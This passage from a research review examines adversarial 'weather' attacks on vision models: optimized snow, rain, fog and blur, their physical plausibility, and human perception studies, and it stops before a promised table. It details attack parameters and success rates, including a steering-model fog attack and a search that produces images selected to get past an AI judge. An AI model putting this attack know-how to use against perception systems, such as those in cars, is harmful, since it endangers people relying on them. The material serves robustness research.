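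The error in these tests is the difference between the program's output in snow and its output in clear air. This difference is not quite the same as a measure of accuracy. If a flake covers a pixel and the program correctly reports the flake's falling motion, that still counts as an error.

Schmalfuss and colleagues added their snow to Sintel, a collection of animated film scenes with known distances and camera positions. The attack works like this:

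1. The program scatters particles through the visible space and gives each one the same downward movement m.
2. It projects each particle onto both frames. For a particle that starts at p, the positions are

   first frame: P(p + u)

   second frame: P(T(p + u) + m + v)

P is the projection onto the image, T accounts for the camera's movement, and u and v are small shifts that start at zero.
3. It blurs out-of-focus particles and multiplies each particle by a visibility of 1/(1 + exp(k(d − D))), where d is the particle's distance and D is the distance of the scene behind it. The visibility is close to 1 in front of an object and close to 0 behind it, and k sets how sharply it changes. The smooth change gives the search a gradient to follow.
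4. The search adjusts u, v, colour and transparency to push the estimated flow towards zero everywhere, with a penalty on large shifts.

The table shows the average change in the program's estimate, in pixels, for 3,000 grey particles on 115 pairs of frames.

| Flow program | Random particles | Positions tuned | Colour and transparency tuned | Everything tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNet2 | 10.23 | 14.08 | 14.06 | 14.23 |
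| FlowNetCRobust | 10.68 | 15.87 | 16.71 | 16.01 |
| SpyNet | 4.42 | 7.71 | 8.94 | 7.78 |
| RAFT | 3.80 | 8.27 | 7.39 | 8.32 |
| GMA | 3.77 | 9.42 | 8.99 | 9.50 |
| FlowFormer | 2.56 | 5.49 | 5.84 | 5.71 |

Optimizing the particles made their effect 2.5 times as large as that of random particles on GMA and 1.4 times as large on FlowNet2. The gain was much smaller than in the haze experiments, where letting the haze vary across the image raised the success rate from a few percent to nearly 100%.

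### Small shifts, shared wind and shared light

The last column of the table looks odd because tuning everything should work at least as well as tuning colour and transparency alone, but it did worse for three of the programs. The likely reason is the step size. Schmalfuss and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rarely moves a value by more than the step size at once. When they tuned everything, they took 750 steps of 0.00001, so no value could move much more than 0.0075. That changes a particle's brightness by at most about one level out of 255, so the search was in effect tuning only the positions. The search over colour and transparency alone took steps 100 times as large.

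The position shifts were also small. Each particle falls 0.2 units between frames, so a shift of 0.0075 could change that distance by about 4% or tilt the particle's path by about 2 degrees. Real snowflakes probably vary by more than this, because they differ in size and shape and flutter as they fall. No single flake in the optimized snow therefore has to move implausibly. The motion of the random snow is less natural, because every flake falls straight down at the same speed.

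The combination of 3,000 shifts is harder to defend. *Semantic-Aware, Physics-Informed, Geometry-Grounded Weather Video Synthesis* (2026), which generates weather for videos without attacking a model, moves its particles by gravity, wind and turbulence. The turbulence comes from a spatial noise field, so neighbouring particles get similar pushes. Schmalfuss and colleagues let the search shift each flake independently of its neighbours. The result is still possible under shared wind, since each flake also flutters on its own, but thousands of independent flutters would have to match one network's weaknesses. Searching instead over a few numbers for the wind's speed, direction and gustiness would show how much of the effect depends on that coincidence.

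Requiring all the flakes to be lit by the same light is a stricter test, and the search over colour and transparency fails it. Its larger steps could take a mid-grey flake to anywhere between about 18% and 82% of full brightness, and neighbouring flakes under the same sky should not differ that much. However, tuning the positions alone was about as effective, so the attack doesn't depend on changing colour or transparency.

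The attack also covers only two frames at a time. Any two positions are consistent with some speed, so two frames constrain a flake's path very little. In a longer video, consecutive pairs share a frame, and the flake's position in that frame would have to work for both pairs. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized each pair separately, so their results don't show whether a failure would last longer than a fraction of a second.

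Oei and colleagues have since extended the renderer to longer paths, pairs of cameras and lighting that depends on the scene, but they left the weather random. Rain and snow still did the most damage overall. RAFT's estimates changed by an average of 1.97 pixels in fog, 7.16 in snow and 42.41 in rain. Large failures in random weather therefore persist with the extra realism, but nobody has shown that optimization still makes them worse. The amounts of rain and snow are also hard to relate to real weather, because Oei and colleagues set them by how much the image changed rather than by rainfall or snowfall rate.

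Schmalfuss and colleagues claim that people cannot tell optimized snow from random snow, but they base this on looking at example images and did not test viewers. The claim is believable because the shifts are tiny.

### Is it the snow or the pattern?

*Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the attack, shows that the snow pattern is largely specific to the program it was optimized against. The search tried to reduce the average length of the estimated arrows to zero. In random snow, GMA's arrows averaged 12.25 pixels. Snow optimized against GMA cut this to 4.42, but snow optimized against two other programs cut it only to 10.33 and 10.67, or 20% to 25% of that reduction. Against SpyNet, snow optimized against other programs did no better than random snow.

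The comparison with pixel attacks suggests the opposite. The next table uses white snow and all of Sintel's training frames, so its figures can't be compared with those for grey particles. The pixel attack is the strongest that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested.

| Flow program | Random snow | Optimized snow | Pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
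| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Random snow disturbed FlowNet2 as much as the pixel attack did. FlowFormer was the most vulnerable to the pixel attack but the least affected by both random and optimized snow. This suggests that optimized snow is more than pixel noise in another form, because otherwise the snow and pixel attacks should rank the programs in roughly the same order.

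Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the difference to how detailed each program's output is. Accurate programs such as FlowFormer detect single flakes and confine the disturbance to them, while cruder ones spread a flake's motion over the background. This explanation also applies to random snow, and Oei and colleagues found the same pattern with random weather.

Optimized fog had little effect. On the 115 pairs, it changed the estimates by between 0.73 pixels for FlowFormer and 3.37 for FlowNetCRobust, while optimized white snow changed them by 7.22 and 18.23. One possible reason is that the fog consisted of only 60 large clouds, so the search tuned about 300 numbers instead of 24,000. Another is that the clouds stayed fixed in the scene and added no movement of their own. *Adverse Weather Optical Flow* (2024) similarly distinguishes falling particles, which mix an independent motion into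 the scene, from static weather such as fog, which weakens its contrast. Schmalfuss and colleagues give no result for random fog on the same 115 pairs, so it is unclear whether optimization increased the fog's effect.

The best evidence that optimized snow exploits a weakness to snow in general is that training on random snow reduces its effect. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT with random snow in half of the frames from one of its training sets, then attacked it again. The effect of optimized snow fell from 9.93 pixels to 3.76, and that of optimized rain from 8.02 to 5.96. RAFT also became slightly more accurate on clear frames. Training on random noise is much less useful against pixel attacks. FlowFormer's training included random noise, and the pixel attack still affected FlowFormer more than any other program.

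So RAFT's weakness came largely from training on too little snow. But the training and test snow came from the same renderer, so the experiment doesn't show that RAFT would do better in real snowfall. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining 3.76 pixels depends on the optimized pattern, because there is no figure for random snow on the same frames.

### Rain with one direction

*Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds one of the constraints that the snow attack lacked by giving all streaks the same direction and length, as if a single wind were blowing. The program starts with bright dots on 0.5% of the pixels, or about 450 dots in a 299 by 299 pixel image. It then copies the dots at small steps along a line and adds up the copies, each with its own weight. The search tunes the dots, the line and the weights, so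 it can still brighten or dim each streak separately.

The streaks don't depend on the scene's geometry, so they are the same size near and far, and none passes behind an object. They can also be too bright. The dots start at 70% to 100% of full brightness and each weight can be as high as 0.3, so a streak could brighten a pixel by about 76 levels out of 255. Garg and Nayar, in their work on rain in video, estimate that a real drop covers a pixel for less than 4% of an exposure of about 30 milliseconds. Even a drop that looked pure white to the camera would add only about 10 levels. Streaks near the upper limit would need a much shorter exposure or an intense light on the drops, such as headlights at night.

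Zhai and colleagues compared this rain with ordinary synthetic rain whose streaks covered the same area. Ordinary rain fooled the classifier Inception v3 on 45.5% of images, and rain optimized against that classifier fooled it on 98.6%. The gain was much smaller on three classifiers that the search had not used, which ordinary rain fooled on 42% to 44% of images and optimized rain on 50% to 63%. Most of the effect on those three could therefore come from the presence of rain rather than from its optimization.

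Even the smaller gain may not be due to the search. The ordinary rain came from a different program, and Zhai and colleagues matched the area of the streaks but not their brightness. Brightness mattered in their own tests, where raising the limit on the weights from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 82.3% to 99.9%. A better control would use the same program with random settings and equally bright streaks.

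They also tried a physical version, spraying water from a watering can and steering the drops with an electric fan to match the amount and direction that the search had chosen. They could not reproduce the weights. An object detector made errors in the example they show, but they report no failure rate and no comparison with an ordinary spray. The test shows that falling water can cause a failure, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show that the optimized settings were responsible.

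*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* shares settings more widely, applying six rain settings to the whole image. Even without the added patches of light, the attack lowered accuracy by 27 to 45 percentage points, compared with 39 to 62 points for the full version. Optimized rain can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when individual streaks aren't tuned. Without a result for random rain of similar density, it isn't clear how much of the reduction required a search.

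### Blur from a lens

Blur has stricter rules than snow or rain, because a camera has only one lens. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, give the radius of the disk that an out-of-focus point makes on the sensor as

r = (w/2) × (F/d) × |d − s| / (s − F)

where w is the width of the lens opening, F is the focal length, d is the distance to the object, and s is the distance at which the lens is focused. For a given camera setting, only d changes across the image. Two objects at the same distance must be equally blurred.

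For example, a camera might have a 50 mm lens with a 28 mm opening, focused at 2 metres, and a 36 mm wide sensor that produces images 1,024 pixels wide. An object at 4 metres then blurs into a disk with a radius of about 5 pixels. For anything beyond the focus distance, the radius never exceeds about 10 pixels.

A small camera of the kind used on cars blurs much less. With a 6 mm lens, a 3 mm opening, focus at 20 metres and pixels 0.003 mm wide, an object at 5 metres has a blur radius of less than half a pixel. Strong blur in such a camera would need another cause, such as a lens knocked out of focus or water on the glass.

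Huang and colleagues based their attack on the formula but generated the blur with a neural network. They trained the network to produce blurred photographs from a sharp image and a map of distances. The attack changes the distance map one pixel at a time, without changing the network. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.3% of the sharp images, 86.4% of those with ordinary blur, and 4.6% of those blurred using an optimized distance map.

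A real lens could not cause this fall. The distances run from 0 to 1, and the attack changed each by at most 0.0003. If the scale covered 10 metres, that would be 3 millimetres. In the 50 mm example, moving an object at 4 metres that far changes its blur radius by about 0.004 pixels, which is far too little to matter. The blurring network must therefore turn tiny changes in its input into much larger changes in the photograph, and the search exploits that. Huang and colleagues could check this by blurring the photographs with the lens formula, using the optimized distances, and testing ResNet-50 on them.

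The transfer results also suggest a pattern specific to one classifier. Images optimized against ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by 82 points more than ordinary blur did, but on three other classifiers the difference was 11 to 12 points.

### Blur from movement

If a camera moves sideways while the shutter is open, the length of the smear is approximately

smear in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance moved / distance to the object

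A camera travelling sideways at 15 metres per second moves 0.15 metres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If its focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away smears over 15 pixels and an object 30 metres away smears over 5. If the camera rotates instead, near and far objects smear by about the same amount. The weight at each point along the smear is the share of the exposure spent there, so steady movement gives equal weights.

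*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that follow these rules to different degrees. The search used Inception v3, and the last column gives the success of the same images against Inception v4.

| Type of blur | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate weights for every pixel | 89.2% | 65.5% |
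| One movement and set of weights for the main object, another for the background | 65.6% | 31.2% |
| One movement and set of weights for the whole image | 62.4% | 29.8% |
| Tuned movements of object and background, equal weights | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary Gaussian blur, not optimized | 34.7% | 22.7% |

The search can tune more than a million numbers when every pixel has its own weights. No camera movement would produce the result, and Guo and colleagues themselves say it looks like added noise.

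Blur with one movement for the whole image still fooled Inception v3 on 62.4% of images, although it has only about 16 free numbers: two for the movement and up to 15 weights that must add up to 1. By the earlier calculation for coordinated snowflakes, the best pattern of 16 numbers shifts the score by only four standard deviations, and about one random draw in 30,000 would shift it as much. A camera could in principle produce uneven weights by slowing down and speeding up during the exposure. Measurements of how hands and vehicle mounts vibrate could show whether the required movements are realistic.

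Steady movement removes most of the advantage. With equal weights, the success rate was 36.4%, barely higher than for ordinary Gaussian blur. The comparison is rough because the two blurs may differ in strength, but it gives little evidence that choosing the direction and length of a steady movement makes blur much more effective.

The simulated motion is also coarser than real motion, because it uses at most 15 copies of the picture to cover up to 40% of the image's width. At that limit, neighbouring copies in an image 299 pixels wide would be 8 pixels apart and could look like separate ghost images, whereas a real exposure would fill the gaps.

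Guo and colleagues then checked their attack with a moving camera in AirSim, a simulator with realistic three-dimensional scenes. They used 70 cars and views from which Inception v3 recognized them. For each view, they set the weights equal, searched for a movement that would fool the classifier, and converted it into a camera path. They then moved the camera along that path and averaged the pictures it took.

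| Classifier | Blur computed from one image | Blur from the moving camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (used in the search) | 97.6% | 85.3% |
| Inception v4 | 87.8% | 9.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 82.9% | 14.6% |
| Xception | 90.2% | 11.0% |

The 85.3% result is the strongest evidence in these experiments that an optimized failure can survive real geometry. The camera recorded a three-dimensional scene while following a straight path that a vehicle or robot arm could reproduce. But there is no result for random movements of the same length. If those also fooled Inception v3 on most views, the search contributed little.

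The other three classifiers failed far less often with the moving camera than with the computed blur. Something in the computed images that isn't essential to motion blur must have caused errors in all four classifiers. One possible cause is the edge of the picture, where sliding a flat image leaves a gap but a moving camera brings new scenery into view.

Guo and colleagues also ran a small test with a mobile phone. They photographed a cup, computed a movement, and moved the phone in that direction during a longer exposure. Inception v3 misclassified the blurred photograph. They adjusted the distance by trial and error, so the test shows that such a movement can cause a misclassification, but not how often one would occur.

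Training on optimized blur reduced errors on blur that was not optimized. Guo and colleagues added 200,000 of their blurred images to the training set of Inception ResNet v2, and its error rate on the motion blur in ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. They compared this model only with one trained on clear images, so training on ordinary motion blur might have helped just as much.

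## Do people see weather, and can they still recognize the scene?

Optics and geometry can rule out some optimized weather, but only tests with human viewers can show whether people notice anything odd about it and still recognize the object behind it. If most people can name the object, the image still contains enough information for a model to name it too. If they also take the snow for ordinary snow, testers can't rely on their eyes to spot an optimized image.

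### Naming the object through optimized snow

Kang and colleagues ran the most relevant recognition test for the 2023 revision of their benchmark, ImageNet-UA. Four paid raters labelled each image, and the majority answer counted. Each rater either chose from a list of categories, knowing that one was correct, or marked the image as too corrupted to label. Raters could look up unfamiliar categories online, and they spent about four seconds on each image. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which is presumably wrong answers.

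| Images | Named correctly | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Optimized snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Optimized "glitch" (greyed image, colours shifted in bands) | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Average over eight attacks, as published | 91.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% |

Every percentage for a single kind of image is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images of each kind. With that many, the drop of 5.4 points from clean photographs to snow is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. (The eight separate scores average 90.8% rather than 91.2%, but the difference hardly matters.)

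Models do far worse than the raters. An ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% on clean photographs to 0.1% in optimized snow, and the best of the ten models in the main comparison keeps only 30.2%. But these figures exaggerate the gap, because the search tailored the snow to each model and not to the raters. A fairer test gives a model snow that was optimized against a different one. When Kang and colleagues tested three other networks on snow optimized against ResNet-50, the networks lost between 17 and 23 points. That is still three to four times the raters' loss, even though the snow in this test was apparently weaker. The raters had other advantages, since they could outvote one rater's mistake and had fewer categories to choose from. Kang and colleagues give the number as both 100 and 200, while the models choose from 1,000.

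The test has no results for the same snow with random settings, so it is unclear whether the raters' extra mistakes came from the optimization or just from snow blocking the scene.

This result also can't be extended to fog or blur. The revision includes optimized versions of both, but Kang and colleagues tested people only on the benchmark's eight main attacks, which include neither. Fog could easily be harder for people than snow, because it removes contrast across the whole image, while snow leaves gaps between the flakes.

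No one asked the raters whether the snow looked real. Images covered with randomly coloured polygons scored 93.0%, three points higher than snow, even though they clearly don't look like natural scenes. The snow result is good evidence that objects remain recognizable under optimized snow, but not that the snow looks realistic.

### Human performance as a requirement

Recognition tests can also help to decide how much bad weather a model should have to handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image should not affect a model if it does not affect people. To compare different kinds of damage on one scale, they define the visual change as

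Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original image's information survives. Δ is close to 1 when almost nothing survives, and Hu and colleagues set it to 0 when people could not see the change or when it improves the image. They then turn human performance into a requirement as follows:

1. They damage 1,000 photographs with random settings, covering the whole range of Δ, and repeat this for each kind of damage.
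2. Online participants see an image for 200 milliseconds and decide whether it contains a car. Five people judge each image, and nobody sees two versions of the same photograph.
3. The researchers group the images by Δ and find the point t at which people become significantly less accurate than on the originals.
4. A model passes if

accuracy on damaged images with Δ ≤ t is at least its accuracy on the originals.

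(A second version of the requirement compares the model's answers before and after the damage, so it needs no correct labels.)

About 2,000 people took part. For ImageNet photographs, t was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur, so people could still spot a car after blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. People tolerated more of both kinds of damage than ImageNet-C includes. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came very close. Within the tolerated range of frost, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other objects fell only from 99.57% to 99.07%.

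This gives testers a better basis for choosing a budget than their own impression of when an image becomes unfair. However, Hu and colleagues did not test fog, rain or snow. VIF suits damage that fades detail or adds noise, so it should work better for uniform fog than for opaque snowflakes. The thresholds also depend on the images and the number of participants. For frost, t was 0.61 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 instead of 0.84. With fewer participants, a small drop in accuracy is harder to detect, so the tolerated range looks wider.

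A model could also pass and still be easy to fool, because an average over random settings can hide rare failures. To cover optimized weather, the test would have to require the model to be right for every setting with Δ ≤ t. Testers would then need to check that people also remain accurate on the images a search selects, because Hu and colleagues measured t only on random images.

### Asking whether an image looks natural

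Many researchers say that their attacks look natural without testing whether people agree. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found 20 papers that described physical attacks, such as patterns painted on cars, as natural or stealthy. Eleven of them reported no experiment to support the description.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then ran their own test, using a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of a car. The car was plain, decorated with ordinary paintwork, or covered with one of five adversarial patterns. At least ten of the 126 participants rated each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5 after looking at it for 2.5 seconds. The plain car averaged 3.93, and the highest-rated adversarial pattern averaged 2.77.

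Ratings need a baseline, as the score for the plain car shows. A snowy image that scored 3.9 might seem far from perfect but be as convincing as anything the simulator can produce. Changing the distance, lighting and camera angle also raised naturalness by as much as 35%. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from 10 metres away. A few well-chosen example images, the usual evidence in papers on optimized weather, could therefore be misleading.

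The attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) imitates natural damage to traffic signs. Without knowing which method had produced each image, 32 people gave the results ratings close to those for real signs. But a worn sign is much simpler to imitate than snowfall, which has to fit the depth, light and motion of a whole scene.

Researchers who build weather simulators have run more studies of this kind, though without trying to fool a model:

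- For *RainyGS* (2025), a method of rendering rain from physical principles, 54 people each judged 15 pairs of images and 15 pairs of videos. They preferred its rain to that of competing methods.
- For *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), people rated rainy versions of eight photographs from 1 to 5. They gave photographs of real rain the highest ratings.
- In the fog comparison by Mohamed and Huang, visibility ranged from 20 to 80 metres. The viewers' agreement score was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

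None of these studies compares optimized weather with random weather from the same renderer, so Schmalfuss and colleagues' claim that people can't tell optimized snow from random snow remains untested. They based that claim on example images.

### Weather that is supposed to pass unnoticed

Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) rely on appearance most openly in *fakeWeather*. They add visible white or grey dots to images to imitate rain, snow or hail on a camera lens. They argue that the dots will go "unnoticed" because people will take them for natural weather, but they did not test this on anyone.

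The images make the claim hard to believe. They come from CIFAR-10 and measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each snowflake is a single, nearly white pixel. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, the same flake would be a square 32 pixels wide. Unlike real snow, the flakes also form a regular grid, on every second row and usually every third column. The published procedure gives 151 flakes, which cover 15% of the picture, and every photograph gets the same ones.

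This is not optimized weather by the definition used here, because the method uses neither the model's gradients nor its answers. The success rates also overstate the effect, because Marchisio and colleagues count every error on 200 test images, including those the model would have made anyway. Snow had a 30% success rate against CapsNet, for example, but CapsNet gets about 20% of clean images wrong. The simulated snow did have a large effect on a 32-layer ResNet, raising its error rate from about 8% on clean images to 79.5%. This shows that a small grid of dots can badly disrupt a classifier, but it doesn't show that real snow would.

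Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, produced far more convincing images and did ask people about them. They trained a neural network to turn sunny road scenes into foggy ones, using photographs of real fog around Zurich as examples. They also rewarded it for misleading a second network that predicts how far to turn a car's steering wheel. The combined loss, which the training tries to minimize, is

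(1 − α) × (image loss) + α × (θ − change in steering angle)

The image loss is lower when the fog resembles the Zurich photographs and when the original scene can be recovered from the foggy one. The weight α sets how strongly training favors misleading the steering model, and θ is the change the researchers want, 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). They chose α = 0.2 and found the image quality "completely wrecked" at α = 0.5.

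This search happens once, during training, and the finished network then adds fog to any photograph. For one steering model, adding the misleading term changed the predicted angle by an average of 1.09 radians compared with fog generated without it. The two kinds of fog also looked different, by about 28 brightness levels out of 255 at a typical pixel, which is roughly half the difference between the ordinary generated fog and the sunny original.

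Ten people then judged the fog. About 48% found the misleading fog realistic enough compared with the Zurich photographs. Asked to choose between fog generated with and without the misleading term, about 43% preferred the misleading version. For a second type of generator, the figures were 44% and 48%.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing optimized and unoptimized weather, but it is weak evidence. If four people out of ten prefer one image, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. An even split would not show that the two fogs look alike, because half the viewers might prefer the paler fog and half the darker one while all of them could easily see the difference. Machiraju and Balasubramanian themselves thought the images looked better without the misleading term.

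They also assume that a person would steer the same way with and without the fog. They need this assumption because a change in the predicted angle might otherwise be a reasonable response to losing sight of the road. They could have tested it by asking people to mark the direction of the road in both images, but did not.

Newer attacks use general-purpose image editors, many of them built on diffusion, which forms a picture by removing noise step by step. Song and colleagues searched over written instructions for an editor called FLUX.2. They fooled eight classifiers on 78% to 98% of images, with no more than 100 queries per image. They used an AI model to judge whether each image was plausible and still showed the same object, and they report no test with people.

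Gemma 4 E4B both wrote the instructions and judged the resulting images, so it may accept flaws that its own instructions caused, such as strange lighting. When it rejects an image, the search uses its comments to try again, so the final image has been selected to get past both the classifier and the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unnatural images and its mistakes are independent, a search that submits ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A separate group of people who see only the final images would be a much better check.

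### What a quality score leaves out

Automatic scores are cheaper than human viewers but often don't match their judgments. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 existing measures with their participants' naturalness ratings. SSIM, which measures how similar an image's structure is to the original, did best, but its rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. LPIPS, another widely used measure, had a correlation of 0.11. A new measure trained on the ratings themselves reached 0.75, but it fell to 0.43 on photographs of real objects instead of simulated ones.

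Scores that compare an image with the clear original are a particularly poor choice for weather, because real snow changes a photograph so much that even a perfect simulation of a blizzard would score badly. One such score is FID, which measures the statistical distance between two sets of images, here the altered images and the originals. Lower scores count as better. Song and colleagues' images scored about 61, while AdvFlow, an attack that makes small changes to pixels, scored about 23 only because it changed the images less.

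Comparing the images with real bad weather instead of clear photographs avoids that problem, but an image can then score well without showing any weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) gives examples of artificial "rain" images that were statistically close to real ones but had no visible rain or wet surfaces, only a blue tint, probably similar to the colour of an overcast day. One "snow" image with a very low distance showed a washed-out scene with no snow. AI judges rejected all of these images. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, AI judges also ranked the methods much as people did, though the paper treats them as a supplement to human viewers, not a replacement.

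Even a score that matched human judgments perfectly would not show that an image is physically plausible. A pale patch over a headlight could be fog near the camera, steam from a drain or faded paint, and all three may produce the same pixels. To check whether fog could have caused it, a tester needs the distance to the car, the scattering coefficient along that line of sight, and measurements of how sharply real fog varies. An instruction such as "add dense fog" provides none of these, so images from an editor may have no physical values to check.

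Scores also become less trustworthy when a search optimizes them. If a tester adds a naturalness score to the attack's objective, the search will favor images that cause model errors and score well, whether or not they look natural. Testers therefore need to check any score that guides a search against one that does not, and preferably against human judgments.

### A study that could settle the perceptual question

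A direct test would show people two versions of the same photograph, one with optimized weather and one with random weather, and ask which one a program had arranged to fool a model. Forcing a choice avoids differences in how people use rating scales and sets a clear baseline of 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The random version should come from the same renderer and contain the same amount of weather, just as Mohamed and Huang matched visibility. For Schmalfuss and colleagues' snow, the best control would move each flake as far as the search did, but in a random direction. For patchy haze, it would use random patches of the same size and strength. Any difference people saw would then come from how the search arranged the weather, not from how much there was.

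Viewers should practise first, with the correct answer shown after each pair, so that they learn what to look for. The researchers should use every image the search produced, including those that failed to fool the model. Some trials should be short videos, because flakes that look ordinary in a still picture might move strangely. Repeating the test at several budgets would show where viewers start to notice the optimization.

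A separate group should do the recognition test. Each person should see each scene only once, either clear, in random weather or in optimized weather. This would supply the comparison missing from ImageNet-UA. If people named 90% of objects in both kinds of snow, the search would have made the images harder for the model but not for people. If they named 96% in random snow and 90% in optimized snow, part of the attack's success would come from hiding things that people also need to see. A third group could compare both kinds of weather with real photographs to check whether the renderer is convincing.

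The study would need to be fairly large, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. If viewers are guessing, about 860 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that they pick the optimized image between 45% and 55% of the time. Judgements by the same person or about the same scene are not fully independent, so a more sensible target would be 50 people judging 40 scenes each, or 2,000 judgements in total, compared with the 440 that Mohamed and Huang collected.

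If practised viewers picked the right image no more often than chance, complaints about how optimized snow looks would be much weaker, and critics would have to argue from physics or probability instead. If viewers usually picked the right image, the next step would be to ask them how they could tell. An odd texture might come from a fault in the renderer that a programmer could fix, while flakes clustered over the object would suggest that the search had put them there.

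## Can chance or nature produce the same failures?

Optimized snow could look real to every human viewer and still be an arrangement that no storm will ever produce. The most direct check is to test the model without optimization. If it also fails when the snow is arranged at random, or when someone sprays real water in front of the camera, the failure doesn't depend on a program that searches for the model's weaknesses.

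### How ImageNet-UA builds its fog and snow

Scores from the two versions of Kang and colleagues' benchmark can't be compared with each other. In 2019–2020, they used 100 of ImageNet's categories, and the search had to produce one particular wrong answer, chosen at random. In 2023, they used all 1,000 categories, counted any wrong answer as a success, and measured the budgets in different units.

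Fog in both versions comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture from coarse to fine:

1. Give each corner of a square a brightness.
2. Set the centre to the average of the four corners plus an offset.
3. Set the middle of each side to the average of its neighbours plus another offset.
4. Treat the result as four smaller squares and repeat with smaller offsets, until every pixel has a value.

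If the corners are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their average is 0.55, and adding an offset of 0.1 makes the centre 0.65. Random fog uses randomly drawn offsets, while optimized fog uses offsets found by the search.

A texture 256 pixels wide takes eight rounds and about 65,000 offsets, so the search can have roughly as many free parameters as pixels. But an offset in the first round brightens or darkens a large part of the image, while one in the last round slightly changes a single pixel. This decrease in effect resembles the limit that the cloud measurements would justify. To follow the −5/3 law, the offsets would have to shrink by about a fifth each time the squares halve in width. Even then, the fog would not depend on how far away objects are.

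In the 2023 version, snow starts as a mostly empty grid with numbers at scattered positions. A filter spreads each number over the neighbouring pixels to make a flake. The search changes only the numbers, so it can brighten or dim a flake but can't move it. The standard test limits the Euclidean length of the whole pattern of changes to 15, which allows the search to change 225 flakes by 1 each, or 22,500 flakes by 0.1 each.

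The main 2023 scores include snow but not fog. The table shows how some of the tested models did.

| Model | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy in optimized snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel attacks | 54.5% | 15.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, trained on extra images | 87.3% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 86.1% | 14.2% |
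| ViT-base, trained against pixel attacks | 76.8% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against pixel attacks | 76.1% | 30.2% |

The models that handled optimized snow best had trained on small, optimized pixel changes and never on snow, which suggests that the snow works partly the way pixel noise does. DINOv2 is a possible exception, but its score may be too high, because its resistance to pixel attacks disappeared under a stronger search.

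Fog differed in the 2019–2020 tests, where Kang and colleagues could make a model robust to optimized fog only by training it on optimized fog. A ResNet-50 trained this way was 85.8% accurate at the weakest of six fog levels and 64.7% accurate at the strongest. Training against pixel attacks therefore doesn't seem to fix the weakness that optimized fog exploits.

### A thousand random tries

In 2023, Kang and colleagues compared their gradient search with a program that tried 1,000 random settings for each image. Averaged over the eight main attacks, the model's accuracy was 74.1% after the random search and 7.2% after the gradient search. The gradient search also used less computation, taking only 80 to 100 steps. If a backward pass through the model takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, 100 steps take about as much as 300 random tries.

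At face value, about 67 in every 100 images had a failing setting that 1,000 random draws missed. When none of 1,000 draws fools the model on an image, the failure rate for that image is probably below 0.3% per draw, but the experiment can't show whether it is one in 1,000 or one in 10²⁰. In the earlier linear model of snowflakes, 1,000 draws have an even chance of finding a failure 3.2 standard deviations away, whereas a search over 3,000 flakes can reach one 55 standard deviations away.

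The 74.1% is also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues don't name the model, and it can't be the ResNet-50 from their separate test of unoptimized attacks, because that model's average accuracy fell to 56.4% after a single random draw. The best of the four models in that test scored 74.7% after one draw. A thousand draws should lower accuracy much more than one, since only one of them has to fool the model. Either the unnamed model was far more robust to random changes than these four, or the 1,000 tries covered only a narrow range of settings.

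The average also hides large differences between attacks. Covering an image with randomly coloured polygons cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3% without any search, and optimizing the polygons lowered it only to 4.3%. With snow, by contrast, nearly all the damage came from optimization.

### Snow tuned on a different model

The next table gives accuracies on the same 1,000 images for unoptimized snow and for snow optimized against each of four models. The Swin-small model was trained against pixel attacks.

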